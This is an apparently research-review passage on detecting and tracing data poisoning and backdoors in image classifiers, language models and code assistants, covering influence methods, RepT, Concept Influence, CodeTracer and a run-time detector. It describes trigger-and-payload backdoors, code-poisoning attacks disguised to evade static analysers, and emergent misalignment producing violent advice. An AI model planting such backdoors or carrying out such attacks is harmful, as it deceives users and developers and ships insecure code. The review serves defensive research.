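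EK-FAC and TRAK often failed to isolate the poisoned images. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-100, EK-FAC caught 121 of the 125 poisoned images, but only by flagging about 13,000 images. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, TRAK had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. This is probably because an influence score measures how much a training image matters to a prediction, and ordinary images of the predicted class matter too.

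Delta-Influence looks instead at how the scores change when the test image changes. It blurs, rotates or recolours the image, pairs it with a random label and calculates the influence of every training image again. For training image $i$, query $q$ and transformation $g_j$, the change is

$$\Delta_{ij} = I(i,\,g_j(q)) - I(i,\,q).$$

The model learned from the poisoned images to connect the trigger with the attacker's label. The transformation breaks that connection, so the poisoned images' scores fall sharply, while the scores of clean images mostly change little or in no consistent direction. Some clean images' scores also fall sharply by chance, so the method repeats the calculation with several transformations and flags an image only if its score falls below a threshold in nearly all of them.

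| Attack and dataset | Poisoned images | EK-FAC recall | EK-FAC precision | Delta-Influence recall | Delta-Influence precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
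| BadNet, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| BadNet, CIFAR-100 | 350 | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

After the researchers deleted the images flagged by Delta-Influence and retrained, the attack worked less than 5% of the time in all six cases. EK-FAC and a method that clusters the model's internal activity each achieved this in three. Delta-Influence's precision is still low, and in the worst case it flagged about 47 clean images for every poisoned one. Removing those clean images barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, but low precision would matter more if someone had to review every flagged item before deleting it. The researchers also tuned the thresholds on a small validation set, and a defender facing an unknown attack might have no suitable examples for that.

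Both parts of the transformation contribute. For BadNet on CIFAR-10, changing only the label found 97.5% of the poison at 4.0% precision, and changing only the picture found 68.9% at 14.4% precision. Using more misclassified images also helps, up to a point. On Imagenette, a set of larger images, 10% of which were poisoned, precision against BadNet rose from 49.0% with one misclassified image to 66.7% with five, but ten were hardly better than five.

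On CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence found less than a fifth of the Witches' Brew poison but still removed the attack completely. When Li and colleagues deleted the rest of the poison instead, the attack still worked every time. Evidently only a few of the poisoned images had any effect. Missed images lower AUROC even if they did nothing, so the method scored 0.38, worse than guessing. Detection scores can therefore be too low for a useful tracing method, or too high for one that merely recognises the trigger.

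*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) describes a method that reverses a text's meaning by adding words such as "Sorry NOT", since text has no obvious equivalent of blurring a picture. A normal example's influence should change sign when the sentiment does, so the method flags examples with strong influence whose sign stays the same. In the main test, Li fine-tuned a small T5 model on 50,000 examples, after replacing people's names with "James Bond" and setting the label to positive in 1,000 of them.

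The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned. Its precision was therefore 3.5%, compared with 2% for random selection, and it missed 977 poisoned examples. Li nevertheless reports that retraining without the 653 examples restored the behaviour of a clean model. This is weak evidence for the method because the attack was mild. It raised the share of positive classifications from 62.1% to 64.4% over all the test tasks, though by around ten percentage points on several of them. Retraining alone might move the figures by a similar amount, so deleting 653 random examples would be a useful comparison.

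A second test trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, to answer "James Bond always wins." With 1% of the data poisoned, six of the ten highest-ranked examples and 15 of the top 100 were poisoned, much better than chance. Li reports that deleting the top 100 and retraining reduced the payload to zero. But GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so around 60 poisoned examples must have remained. Either those had little effect, as with Witches' Brew, or something else about the retraining stopped the backdoor from forming.

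### Two backdoor tests with conflicting results

Gradient methods have had both their best results and some of their worst on larger language models, in two papers from the same research group. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, introduced RepT, which uses the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. RepT's gradient describes how to change these representations, instead of the model's parameters, to make a given response more likely.

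For each example, RepT joins two vectors into a signature. One is the representation $H$ of the last prompt token, which should summarise the prompt. The other is the gradient $g$ at the first response token, which indicates how the model would have to adjust to begin that response. The score is the cosine similarity between the signatures of the training example and the reported output:

$$h(z)=\big[H_{\text{last}}(z),\; g_{\text{first}}(z)\big],\qquad I(z,q)=\cos\big(h(z),h(q)\big).$$

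The backdoor test used 5,000 instructions from Alpaca, 5% of them poisoned. Each poisoned instruction began with the trigger "TY", and its response had "You are stupid!" inserted into it. The backdoor worked more than 99% of the time in all three models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. RepT reached an AUPRC of 1.000 on each model. The best gradient method, LESS, reached at most 0.113, and several others were close to the 0.05 expected from a random ranking.

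RepT also did well at tracing harmful answers and planted factual errors, such as the claim that the symbol for silver is Na. In the silver test, it could identify "Na" as the responsible token in a training example. The gradient methods did less badly on these tasks, and LESS scored 0.591 to 0.728 on harmful answers. Li and colleagues attribute much of the gradient methods' weakness to response length. Each example's gradient is an average over its tokens, and short responses tend to have larger gradients, so a few short examples can dominate the ranking.

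RepT also needs little storage, about 14 kilobytes per example for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, an index of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take up about 45 terabytes, much less than the 760 terabytes estimated for TrackStar. But the researchers tested RepT only on small fine-tuning datasets, and they describe applying it to pretraining corpora as a substantial engineering challenge.

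The near-perfect scores may be due to the trigger alone. All the poisoned prompts began with "TY", and the researchers added no harmless examples with the same trigger, so a text search for "TY" would probably have found the poison just as well. To test whether a method traces the backdoor or only recognises the trigger, researchers also need training examples that pair the trigger with a harmless response.

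In September 2026, Li and colleagues included such examples in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, the paper that separates the behaviour, the intervention and the training process. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with explanations. The trigger was a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. It led to a wrong answer only if the question also belonged to a "Review Set". Questions in a "Practice Set" had the same note but the right answer. The trigger and context each had four variants, so the model could not rely on one fixed phrase.

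| | RepT test (2025) | ScienceQA test (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 250 | 500 |
| Harmless examples with the trigger | None | 500 |
| Trigger | "TY" at the start | A note that works only in one context |
| Payload | An insult in the response | One wrong answer letter |
| Attack success | Over 99% | 80.9% |
| AUPRC of TracIn measuring loss | 0.049 to 0.066 | 0.481 |
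| AUPRC of TracIn measuring the answer logit | Not tested | 0.872 |
| AUPRC of a representation method | 1.000 (RepT) | 0.492 (plain similarity) |

The ScienceQA test ranked the methods in the opposite order from the RepT comparison. TracIn did best there when it measured the logit of the wrong answer letter, and 95% of its top 250 examples were poisoned. When it measured the loss over the whole response, its AUPRC was only 0.481. The poisoned response contains an ordinary, correct explanation followed by one wrong letter, so the average loss mostly reflects the explanation. Measuring the loss on the explanation alone gave an AUPRC of 0.104, about the same as a random ranking. The RepT comparison used TracIn only with the loss, so its poor result there doesn't show how well it would do with a better measure.

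Plain representation similarity did not reliably distinguish poisoned examples from harmless ones containing the trigger. Of its 500 top-ranked examples, 49% were poisoned and 21% were harmless examples containing the trigger, whereas a random selection would have included about 10% of each. TracIn with the answer logit selected almost none of these harmless examples. The AUPRC of representation similarity also varied widely between training runs, averaging 0.492 with a standard deviation of 0.283.

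The 2026 paper did not run RepT on the harder test, so its results do not show that RepT would fail there. Plain similarity compares only the representations, whereas RepT's signature also contains a gradient that depends on the response. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that this difference matters. Li and colleagues gave some ScienceQA questions wrong answers without any trigger, and plain similarity found those with an AUPRC of just 0.100. Combining similarity with signals for how each training answer and the queried answer would change the model raised the AUPRC to 0.984. Neither signal helped by itself. RepT might therefore cope with harmless uses of the trigger, but nobody has shown that it does.

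TracIn's good result also seems to depend on using several saved copies of the model. Gradient similarity, which uses only the finished model, had an AUPRC of 0.221 with the same answer logit, and TRAK and LESS did no better. The low-loss penalty could explain the difference. A developer who kept only the final weights would be limited to the weaker methods.

TracIn's lead doesn't hold for every model. It scored 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B-it, against 0.258 for plain similarity, but only 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where plain similarity scored 0.626. Llama had learned the backdoor less well, with an attack success rate of 49.0%, but it is unclear whether that explains the difference.

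The best measure also depends on the kind of poison. Li and colleagues trained a model on data in which some answers had the wrong letter and others had an explanation copied from a different question, on the same topic where possible. The answer logit and the margin over the next-best answer detected the wrong letters well, with AUPRCs of 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13. For the copied explanations, gradient similarity did much better with the explanation loss (0.596) than with the answer margin (0.242). An investigator therefore has to decide which part of an output is bad before choosing what to measure, which is easy for a wrong letter but harder for a long answer with a subtle slant.

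### Deleting the top tenth

Li and colleagues tested the ScienceQA rankings by deleting the 500 highest-ranked examples, a tenth of the data, and retraining. With TracIn and the answer logit, attack success fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, and accuracy on clean questions barely changed. Deleting exactly the 500 poisoned examples lowered attack success only slightly further, to 5.0%.

| How the researchers chose the 500 deleted examples | Share of the poison deleted | Attack success after retraining |
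|---|---|---|
| The poisoned examples themselves | 100% | 5.0% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, loss | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| Representation similarity | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| LESS, answer margin | 23.7% | 80.3% |
| Random choice | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Harmless examples with the trigger | 0% | 81.1% |

Deleting examples by answer margin left about 126 poisoned examples in the data, but the backdoor still failed to form. Partial deletion may not be enough for simpler backdoors. A trigger that works only in one context is presumably harder to learn than a single odd phrase, so it may need more examples. In the image experiments, the defender had to find nearly all the poison for the frequency trigger.

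The two averages near 57% are misleading by themselves. Each covers three runs, with standard deviations of 35 and 41 percentage points, so some retrained models had mostly lost the backdoor while others had kept it. Removal tests can be noisy even when most of the poison remains. LESS with the loss deleted only 11.3% of the poison, about as much as a random choice would, yet average attack success fell to 62.0%, with a standard deviation of 29 points, so at least one model must have lost much of the backdoor. The same thing could have happened in the "James Bond" experiments, where deleting a small part of the poison appeared to remove the whole effect.

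### Tracing broad misbehaviour to narrow data

In these backdoor tests, the payload in the training data looks much like the reported output. This resemblance is missing in emergent misalignment, where a model trained on insecure code may give a malicious answer about an unrelated subject. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that a single reported answer is a poor query in such cases because it contains so much incidental detail. One of their models answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

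Their alternative is to ask which examples strengthened a general trait. Earlier researchers had found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. If $v$ is such a direction and $a(q,\theta)$ is the model's activity on the query, Concept Influence uses the ordinary influence formula but sets the behaviour to

$$f(\theta)=v^\top a(q,\theta).$$

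The score then estimates how much a training example pushed the model towards the trait. For the revenge answer, this method found data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were bad and half were normal. They ranked the examples, deleted different fractions of them, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and had another language model rate its answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Deleting the highest-ranked examples lowered the rating substantially on every dataset, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions throughout.

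Training on the full insecure-code dataset had a weaker effect, with an evil rating of only about 1. Training on just the most influential examples raised the rating roughly tenfold. A small part of the data therefore seems to cause most of the misalignment, which labelling every insecure file as equally bad would miss. The same code caused no misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B, so there was nothing to trace in that model.

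Faster versions of the method leave out the parameter gradients. The simplest, called Vector Filter, measures how strongly a training example activates the trait direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. Vector Filter worked well when the training data resembled the reported behaviour, as with bad medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on the faulty maths. This is a serious weakness for tracing poison, since an attacker can choose training data that looks nothing like the payload. A defender also has to name the trait in advance, and a fondness for one country or company, for example, would need its own direction.

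The method has been tested once on data that nobody had deliberately poisoned. OpenAssistant is a public collection of conversations, of which about 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on the English part raised its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. When Kowal and colleagues used Vector Filter to keep only the safest 5% of the data, the rating was 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well as when trained on all of it. Some of the improvement may come from training on less data, which changes the model less.

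*SimpleLoRIF* (October 2026) reported less encouraging results for tracing emergent misalignment to insecure code. It separated insecure from secure examples with an AUROC of 0.604 for one model and 0.865 for another. If the scores for both groups are roughly bell-shaped and equally spread out, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the secure files would catch about 2.5% of the insecure ones in the first model and 22% in the second. Attribution can therefore trace a malicious answer to code that shares no wording with it, but its reliability varies so much between models that a developer couldn't assume it would be reliable for a new one.

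### Small datasets and plentiful poison

All these tests are easier than a real investigation in some respects. Most of the language-model datasets contained a few thousand examples, and even the largest tests had about 50,000. The poison was also common, making up 0.25% to 1% of the CIFAR images, 1% or 2% of the data in the "James Bond" tests, 5% in the RepT backdoor test, 10% in the ScienceQA test and half of each Concept Influence dataset. By contrast, the code-poisoning setting of Gao and colleagues had 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, or 0.025%.

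TracIn did well on ScienceQA, but most of its flags would be wrong at that share. The 250 examples it ranked highest contained about 237 poisoned and 13 clean or harmless ones, which gives a recall of 47% and a false positive rate of about 0.3%. With the same error rates on the code dataset, TracIn would find nine or ten of the 20 planted files and also flag about 235 clean ones. About one flagged file in 26 would be poisoned, compared with 19 in 20 flagged examples on ScienceQA. A team could still check 245 files by hand if its members could recognise the bad ones. But deleting those files wouldn't necessarily remove the backdoor, since about half the poison would remain.

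Nearly all the tests also start from a bad output that somebody has already identified. Kowal and colleagues describe a partial exception. They planted a backdoor in a story-writing model and compared its internal features with those of the original model. Without knowing the trigger, they used features that existed only in the backdoored model to find the poisoned examples, with an AUPRC of 0.946. However, the model had only 33 million parameters, and a developer would need to suspect the fine-tuning data before making such a comparison.

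Tracing a bad output can require the prompt that produced it as well as the output itself. In the ScienceQA test, TracIn's AUPRC fell from 0.872 to 0.308 when Li and colleagues kept the wrong answer but removed the trigger from the question. It fell to 0.061, worse than a random ranking, when they kept the trigger but used the correct answer. Tracing would probably also suffer if a user reported a bad answer but paraphrased the question or left out a line of the prompt that seemed irrelevant.

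## Tracing insecure code completions to poisoned repository files

Influence methods work with gradients, which are hard for a person to interpret. Insecure code allows a more direct approach, because a programmer who understands the flaw in a completion can describe it and search the training files for the same flaw. Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer, which uses language models to automate this process. They tested it on attacks from several earlier papers. These attacks had become steadily harder to spot in training data.

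### From visible flaws to disguised ones

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) added openly insecure files to the training data of two code-completion models. One attack promoted ECB, an outdated encryption mode that leaves patterns in the data visible. Before the attack, a model based on GPT-2 never ranked ECB first among its suggestions, and afterwards it always did. The attacker could also target one company or project by using text found only in its files as the trigger, although the effect sometimes spread to other projects. Two detectors that looked for unusual activity inside the model wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of clean inputs. But anyone who knew to look for ECB could have found the planted files with a simple search.

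Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, hid the insecure code in comments. Static analysers, which scan source code for known flaws, usually ignore comments, but models still learn from them. With 160 poisoned files in a set of 80,000, the model gave at least one insecure suggestion in ten tries for 41% of test prompts, almost as often as when the insecure code was outside comments. In the attack that gave the paper its name, the planted files never contain the complete insecure code, and the model learns to fill the gap with a word from the user's own code. This worked about half as often, but a search for the complete insecure code, like one a coding assistant's code-reference feature might run, would find none of the planted files.

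In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), Yan, Wang and colleagues present CodeBreaker, an attack that uses GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code. The rewritten code still works, but static analysers no longer detect the flaw, and GPT-4 usually doesn't either. The poisoned model reproduces this disguised code, so scanning its completions doesn't help much. *Poison with Style* (2026) presents a more recent attack on code models.

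Scanning the training data in advance is therefore unreliable. When Gao and colleagues tried it for one vulnerability, the static analyser CodeQL missed between 47% and 100% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. A language model used to detect insecure code missed 62% to 89%. CodeTracer also has a language model read training files, but only after a user has reported a bad completion, so it can check for that specific flaw.

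### Following one completion through CodeTracer

The paper's example is a web application built with Flask, a Python framework. A programmer begins a function that displays an "add user" page. The code contains the trigger, a comment about processing the template with a secure method. The poisoned assistant completes the function by loading jinja2, a library that fills in web-page templates, in a roundabout way and using it to build the page. Flask's own template function neutralizes any code a visitor types into a form. Calling jinja2 instead skips this protection, so an attacker could submit a script that runs in other visitors' browsers.

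Suppose the programmer notices and reports the completion. CodeTracer gives the prompt and the completion to GPT-4.1, which writes a structured summary called a fingerprint. The fingerprint identifies the problem as unsafe template rendering and explains in plain language why the code is dangerous. It also lists other ways to write or disguise the same operation and quotes the dangerous lines. It ends with a note that the code is unsafe only if nothing else has cleaned the input.

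The next stage reduces the 80,000 or so training files to a shortlist. CodeTracer takes the dangerous lines from the fingerprint and runs them through UniXcoder, a model that turns code into a list of numbers so that similar pieces of code get similar numbers. It does the same for every function in every training file. If $\hat c$ is the reported snippet, $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the functions in file $d$, and $f$ is the encoder, the file's score is

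$$\mathcal{H}(\hat c,d)=\max_{1\le i\le n}\cos\big(f(\hat c),f(d_i)\big).$$

A file's score therefore depends only on its closest function. If CodeTracer encoded whole files, a few dangerous lines would have little effect on a long file's encoding. The 500 highest-scoring files go on to the last stage.

There, GPT-4.1 compares the fingerprint with one candidate file at a time and outputs "yes" if the file shows the same unsafe behaviour, ignoring differences in names and formatting. CodeTracer reports every file that gets a "yes" as poisoned. In the tests with this kind of disguised jinja2 code, the final list contained 32 clean files and nearly all of the 20 planted ones.

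### How much of the poison it finds

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Salesforce's CodeGen models on 80,000 clean Python files from popular GitHub repositories. Most attacks added 20 poisoned files, but TrojanPuzzle added 140 because it needs several variants of each file. The experiments covered eight main attacks and three vulnerabilities: direct use of jinja2, web requests that skip the certificate check, and servers that accept connections from any network. For each attack, they prompted the poisoned model to produce 100 malicious completions, which stood in for user reports.

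CodeTracer's false negative rate was 0.03 or lower in all 24 combinations. The attacks succeeded on 17% to 89% of test prompts before the researchers deleted the flagged files and retrained, and on 3% or less afterward in every combination. Each report took about 47 seconds and cost about $0.33, less than a tenth of a cent per shortlisted file.

In four of the 24 tests, the paper's counts of correctly classified files contradict these rates. If the counts were right, CodeTracer would have missed all the poison in three of those tests and about half in the fourth. The counts are probably wrong, because attack success in all four fell to 1% or lower after deletion.

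Each stage contributes to the result. On the jinja2 attacks, leaving out the fingerprint raised the false negative rate to between 0.31 and 0.51. Comparing files as ordinary text instead of code raised it to between 0.40 and 0.95, and replacing the final judgment with a clustering algorithm raised it to between 0.40 and 0.85. The choice of language model mattered much less. Five alternatives to GPT-4.1, including the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, all had false negative rates of 0.04 or lower.

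The ten competing methods nearly always missed more than half of the poison. Most were designed for other tasks. Three came from research on identifying which AI agent in a team caused a failure. One of these, All-at-Once, gives the language model every candidate file in a single input and missed at least 86% of the poison in every test. Several others trace an answer to passages in the model's prompt, where a poisoned training file never appears. Poison Forensics, which clusters the training data, missed between 17% and 89%. Gao and colleagues explain that the poisoned code was too similar to clean code to form its own cluster.

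The comparison left out TracIn, EK-FAC and the other gradient methods from the earlier tests, although a developer could compute gradients for 80,000 files from the finished model. It is therefore unknown whether CodeTracer would beat a well-chosen influence method on the same poison.

### One correct flag in three

For the attack with openly insecure jinja2 code, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. That is a false positive rate of 0.05%, which the paper rounds to 0.00. CodeTracer also found nearly all of the 20 poisoned files, so its list had about 60 entries and its precision was

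$$\frac{20}{20+40}\approx 0.33.$$

Only about one in three of the files CodeTracer flagged was poisoned. Overall accuracy does not reflect this. All-at-Once missed 86% of the same poisoned files but classified 79,988 of the 80,020 files correctly, slightly more than CodeTracer's 79,980.

The shortlist kept the number of false flags low. About 480 of the 500 shortlisted files were clean, and the language model wrongly flagged 40 of them, or one in twelve. At that error rate, it would have flagged over 6,000 clean files if it had judged all 80,000. The true number would probably be lower, because most files look nothing like the reported code.

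Some of the flagged clean files may contain the flaw. Yan and colleagues counted each insecure call in 432,243 ordinary files from a similar GitHub collection. The table scales these counts to the sizes of CodeTracer's test sets and compares them with CodeTracer's false flags for the seven attacks that used 20 poisoned files.

| Vulnerability | Clean files flagged, out of 80,000 | Precision | Ordinary files with the insecure call, per 80,000 | Ordinary files with the insecure call, per 8 million |
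|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use of jinja2 | 26 to 51 | 28% to 43% | 2 | 185 |
| Certificate check turned off | 25 to 72 | 22% to 44% | 87 | 8,700 |
| Server open to any network | 32 to 69 | 22% to 38% | 4 | 440 |

The number of false flags hardly depends on how common the insecure call is. For jinja2, most of the flagged clean files cannot contain the exact call that Yan and colleagues searched for. They may contain the same flaw in another form, or the language model may have been wrong. For the certificate check, some clean files that contain the insecure call were probably not flagged.

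Precision was higher for TrojanPuzzle, at 72% to 83%, because there were seven times as many poisoned files to find. How much precision matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged files. Deleting 40 clean files along with the poisoned ones does almost no harm when 80,000 remain. But if the developer banned the accounts that contributed the flagged files, most of those accounts could be innocent. The developer could also read 60 flagged files quickly, and a comment that 20 of them share would stand out. However, some attacks on code models are triggered by an ordinary programming situation, such as displaying a web page, rather than by a fixed phrase.

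A larger test used 8 million clean files and the same number of poisoned files as before. The false negative rate was still 0.02 or lower, so nearly all the poisoned files must have ranked among the 500 closest. This is strong evidence that the search can find rare poisoned files. However, the reported false positive rate of 0.00 doesn't measure precision. CodeTracer can flag at most 500 files, and even 480 false flags among 8 million clean files would be a rate of only 0.006%. With 20 poisoned files, precision could have been anywhere from 4% to 100%.

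The larger test also used only jinja2, the rarest of the three insecure calls. At Yan and colleagues' rates, 8 million files would contain about 8,700 that turn off the certificate check, far too many for a list of 500. A disguised payload should still stand out, because few ordinary files share the disguise, but openly insecure planted files might not. Attackers may also prefer common flaws. Aghakhani and colleagues found that direct use of jinja2 was the hardest of their four vulnerabilities to teach a model. They attribute this to its rarity, since they found the call only seven times in 18,310 repositories.

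### Resemblance without proof of cause

CodeTracer does not use the model that generated the bad completion. Suppose two code assistants produce the same unsafe jinja2 function, one because of 20 planted files and the other because of something it learned in pretraining. If a developer searched the same set of files for both, CodeTracer would return essentially the same list of files. For the second assistant, that list would be wrong about the cause, even if every file on it contained the flaw.

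Influence scores shrink when a model has learned the poison well or when many planted files teach it the same behavior. CodeTracer avoids both problems because it ignores the model and evaluates each file by its content. But it would be useless against poison that doesn't resemble its payload, such as the number lists used to train a model to answer in German.

The paper's evidence that the flagged files caused the attacks comes from retraining the model without them. This removed the backdoor in every test, so the list must have included enough of the files responsible. The competing methods provide a rough control, because they often deleted more than 100 files and usually left the attack working. The CodePoisoner attack succeeded on 62% of jinja2 prompts at first, but on only 33% to 43% after any of the ten competing methods had deleted files, although at least 60% of the poison remained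 each time. Retraining may therefore have weakened that attack by itself, but it can't explain why CodeTracer's deletions brought the success rates of all 24 attacks close to zero. A developer who deletes the flagged files without retraining and testing the model doesn't have this evidence that those files were responsible.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether CodeTracer could distinguish the responsible files from other poisoned files. They planted files from four attacks at once and treated only one attack as the source of the reported completion. CodeTracer found nearly all of that attack's files, with a reported false positive rate of 0.00. But these figures cannot show that it distinguished the attacks. All four taught the same jinja2 flaw in different forms, and CodeTracer's final stage is designed to ignore such differences. If it had also flagged all 60 files from the other three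 attacks and 40 clean files, the false positive rate would have been 0.12%, which still rounds to 0.00.

Two further tests assumed an attacker who knew exactly how CodeTracer works. In one, the attacker padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code to make them look less like the reported snippet. In the other, the attacker added comments meant to mislead the language model in the final stage. CodeTracer's false negative rates were 0.05 and 0.02, respectively, and the competing methods missed far more. Gao and colleagues attribute the first result partly to comparing functions instead of whole files, but this can't be the full explanation because the padding was inside the malicious functions. Both tests used only jinja2, and the researchers designed the attacks themselves, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

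### When nobody notices, or nobody planted the flaw

CodeTracer depends on users' reports, and a small laboratory study by Yan and colleagues suggests that programmers often won't notice a bad completion. Ten programmers used a poisoned assistant without knowing that the study was about security. Nine accepted at least one of two malicious suggestions unchanged, and the tenth made small changes that left the flaw in place. Six of the ten had security experience. A developer could instead test the model for bad completions, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) does, and then trace any it found.

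The developer also needs the fine-tuning files and a clean pretrained model. If the poison was in the pretraining data, CodeTracer would search the wrong files. It would probably still flag some of them, since it flagged at least 25 clean files in every main test. If the developer deleted those files and repeated the fine-tuning, the backdoor would remain, which would at least give the developer a reason to check the pretraining data.

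Searching the pretraining data would be harder. The Stack v2, a public collection of source code for training models, contains about 583 million different files, roughly 7,300 times as many as CodeTracer's main test. It covers over 600 languages, so rates measured in Python files don't carry over directly. But even if files that turn off the certificate check were only a tenth as common there as in Yan and colleagues' collection, there would be about 64,000 of them. A language model could judge them all for about $42 at CodeTracer's reported cost per file. The greater difficulty is that most of the files it flagged would really contain the flaw, so removing false positives wouldn't narrow the search much.

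The developer would then need other evidence to separate the planted files from the others. The trigger could help, but CodeTracer searches only for code that resembles the completion, and the fingerprint in the paper's example omits the triggering comment. Deleting the suspected files and repeating the pretraining to confirm the result would also take far more compute than repeating the fine-tuning.

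A reported completion may also occur without an attack. Before poisoning a CodeGen model, Aghakhani and colleagues checked whether it already wrote the four kinds of insecure code. Within ten tries, it produced a file-access flaw for 12.5% of the relevant prompts and a database flaw for 2.5%, but it never produced the other two. The clean GPT-2 model that Schuster and colleagues tested always included ECB among its top five encryption suggestions. CodeTracer would label files containing such flaws as poisoned, even though the programmers who wrote them had only made common mistakes. The list of labelled files could still be useful for cleaning the data, but deleting them might not change the model's behaviour if it had learned to produce the flaws in pretraining.

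It may be better to repair ordinary mistakes in the data before training. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) searched almost all public repositories for newer versions of files in The Stack v2. About 17% of the files had a newer version, and about 17% of those newer versions fixed a bug, so roughly 3% of the collection could be replaced with corrected code. Even the deduplicated version of the dataset contained code vulnerable to 6,947 publicly catalogued security flaws. This method wouldn't find an attacker's file that nobody had corrected.

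Jahanshahi and Mockus also found that the dataset often lists the wrong origin for a file, because programmers copy code between projects. Even if an insecure completion is correctly traced to a planted file, the repository listed for that file may belong to someone who copied it without noticing the flaw, rather than to the attacker.

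## Flagging suspicious outputs at run time without the training data

A company that downloads a finished model has no training files for a tool like CodeTracer to search, and by the time a user complains, the insecure code may already be running. Keenan and colleagues designed their detector for this situation. It flags an output that a small set of trusted examples can't explain, without trying to identify the training example that caused it.

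### Watching losses rise and fall together

The method builds on a way of estimating influence that Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, developed to avoid the Hessian. They make many slightly altered copies of a model and record which losses move together. If two examples depend on the same parameters, a change that makes the model worse at one will usually make it worse at the other. For parameters $w$ sampled near the trained values, the influence of example $z$ on a behaviour $\phi$ is

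$$I(z,\phi)=-\operatorname{Cov}_w\big(\ell(z;w),\,\phi(w)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. For small changes to a well-behaved model, this is close to the classical influence formula with damping.

To use this as a detector, the defender first records the model's answer to each trusted prompt and to the suspect prompt. The defender then alters the parameters in a long series of small steps. Each step combines a gradient update on other clean examples, a pull towards the original parameters and random noise. After every step, the defender measures the loss on each recorded answer, which is high if the altered model assigns that answer a low probability.

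Suppose that five steps gave these losses:

| Altered model | Trusted answer | Ordinary new answer | Triggered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The covariance between the trusted column and another column is the average of their row-by-row products, after subtracting each column's average. It is 0.009 for the ordinary answer and 0.012 for the triggered one. The triggered answer has the higher covariance only because its losses vary so widely. Keenan and colleagues found that this happens with real backdoors too, so they normally use the correlation, which divides the covariance by the two standard deviations. The correlation is 0.90 for the ordinary answer and 0.22 for the triggered one. The detector's basic score is the average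 correlation with all the trusted examples, and a low score is a warning.

### The flat-direction argument

Keenan and colleagues explain the low correlation by the curvature of the loss on trusted examples. Moving the parameters in a sharp direction quickly makes the model worse at those examples, while moving them in a flat direction hardly affects it. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would damage ordinary answers, and routine tests would probably reveal it. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact should therefore lie in flat directions, which normal behaviour barely depends on.

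If $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, and $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the parts of two examples' gradients in that direction, the covariance of their losses is approximately

$$\sum_i \frac{g_i\,g'_i}{\beta\lambda_i+\gamma}.$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling protects clean performance, and $\gamma$ controls how close it stays to the original parameters. If the trusted example's gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the triggered example's lies entirely in flat ones, every term is zero. The altered models also move furthest in flat directions, where the denominator is small, which may be why losses on triggered answers vary so much.

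Real gradients overlap, and the researchers measured how much in a network that classifies handwritten digits. It has about 12,500 parameters, few enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For clean images, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. Their theory combines the overlap and the size of the swings into one number that must exceed 1 for detection to work. That number was 1.15, a narrow margin, and they have not checked the geometry in large models.

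The experimental setup also favoured the argument, because the researchers trained the network on clean data first and added the backdoor afterwards. The backdoor had to fit around existing behaviour. A model that encounters poison throughout pretraining learns the normal behaviour and the backdoor together, and the two might share more parameters.

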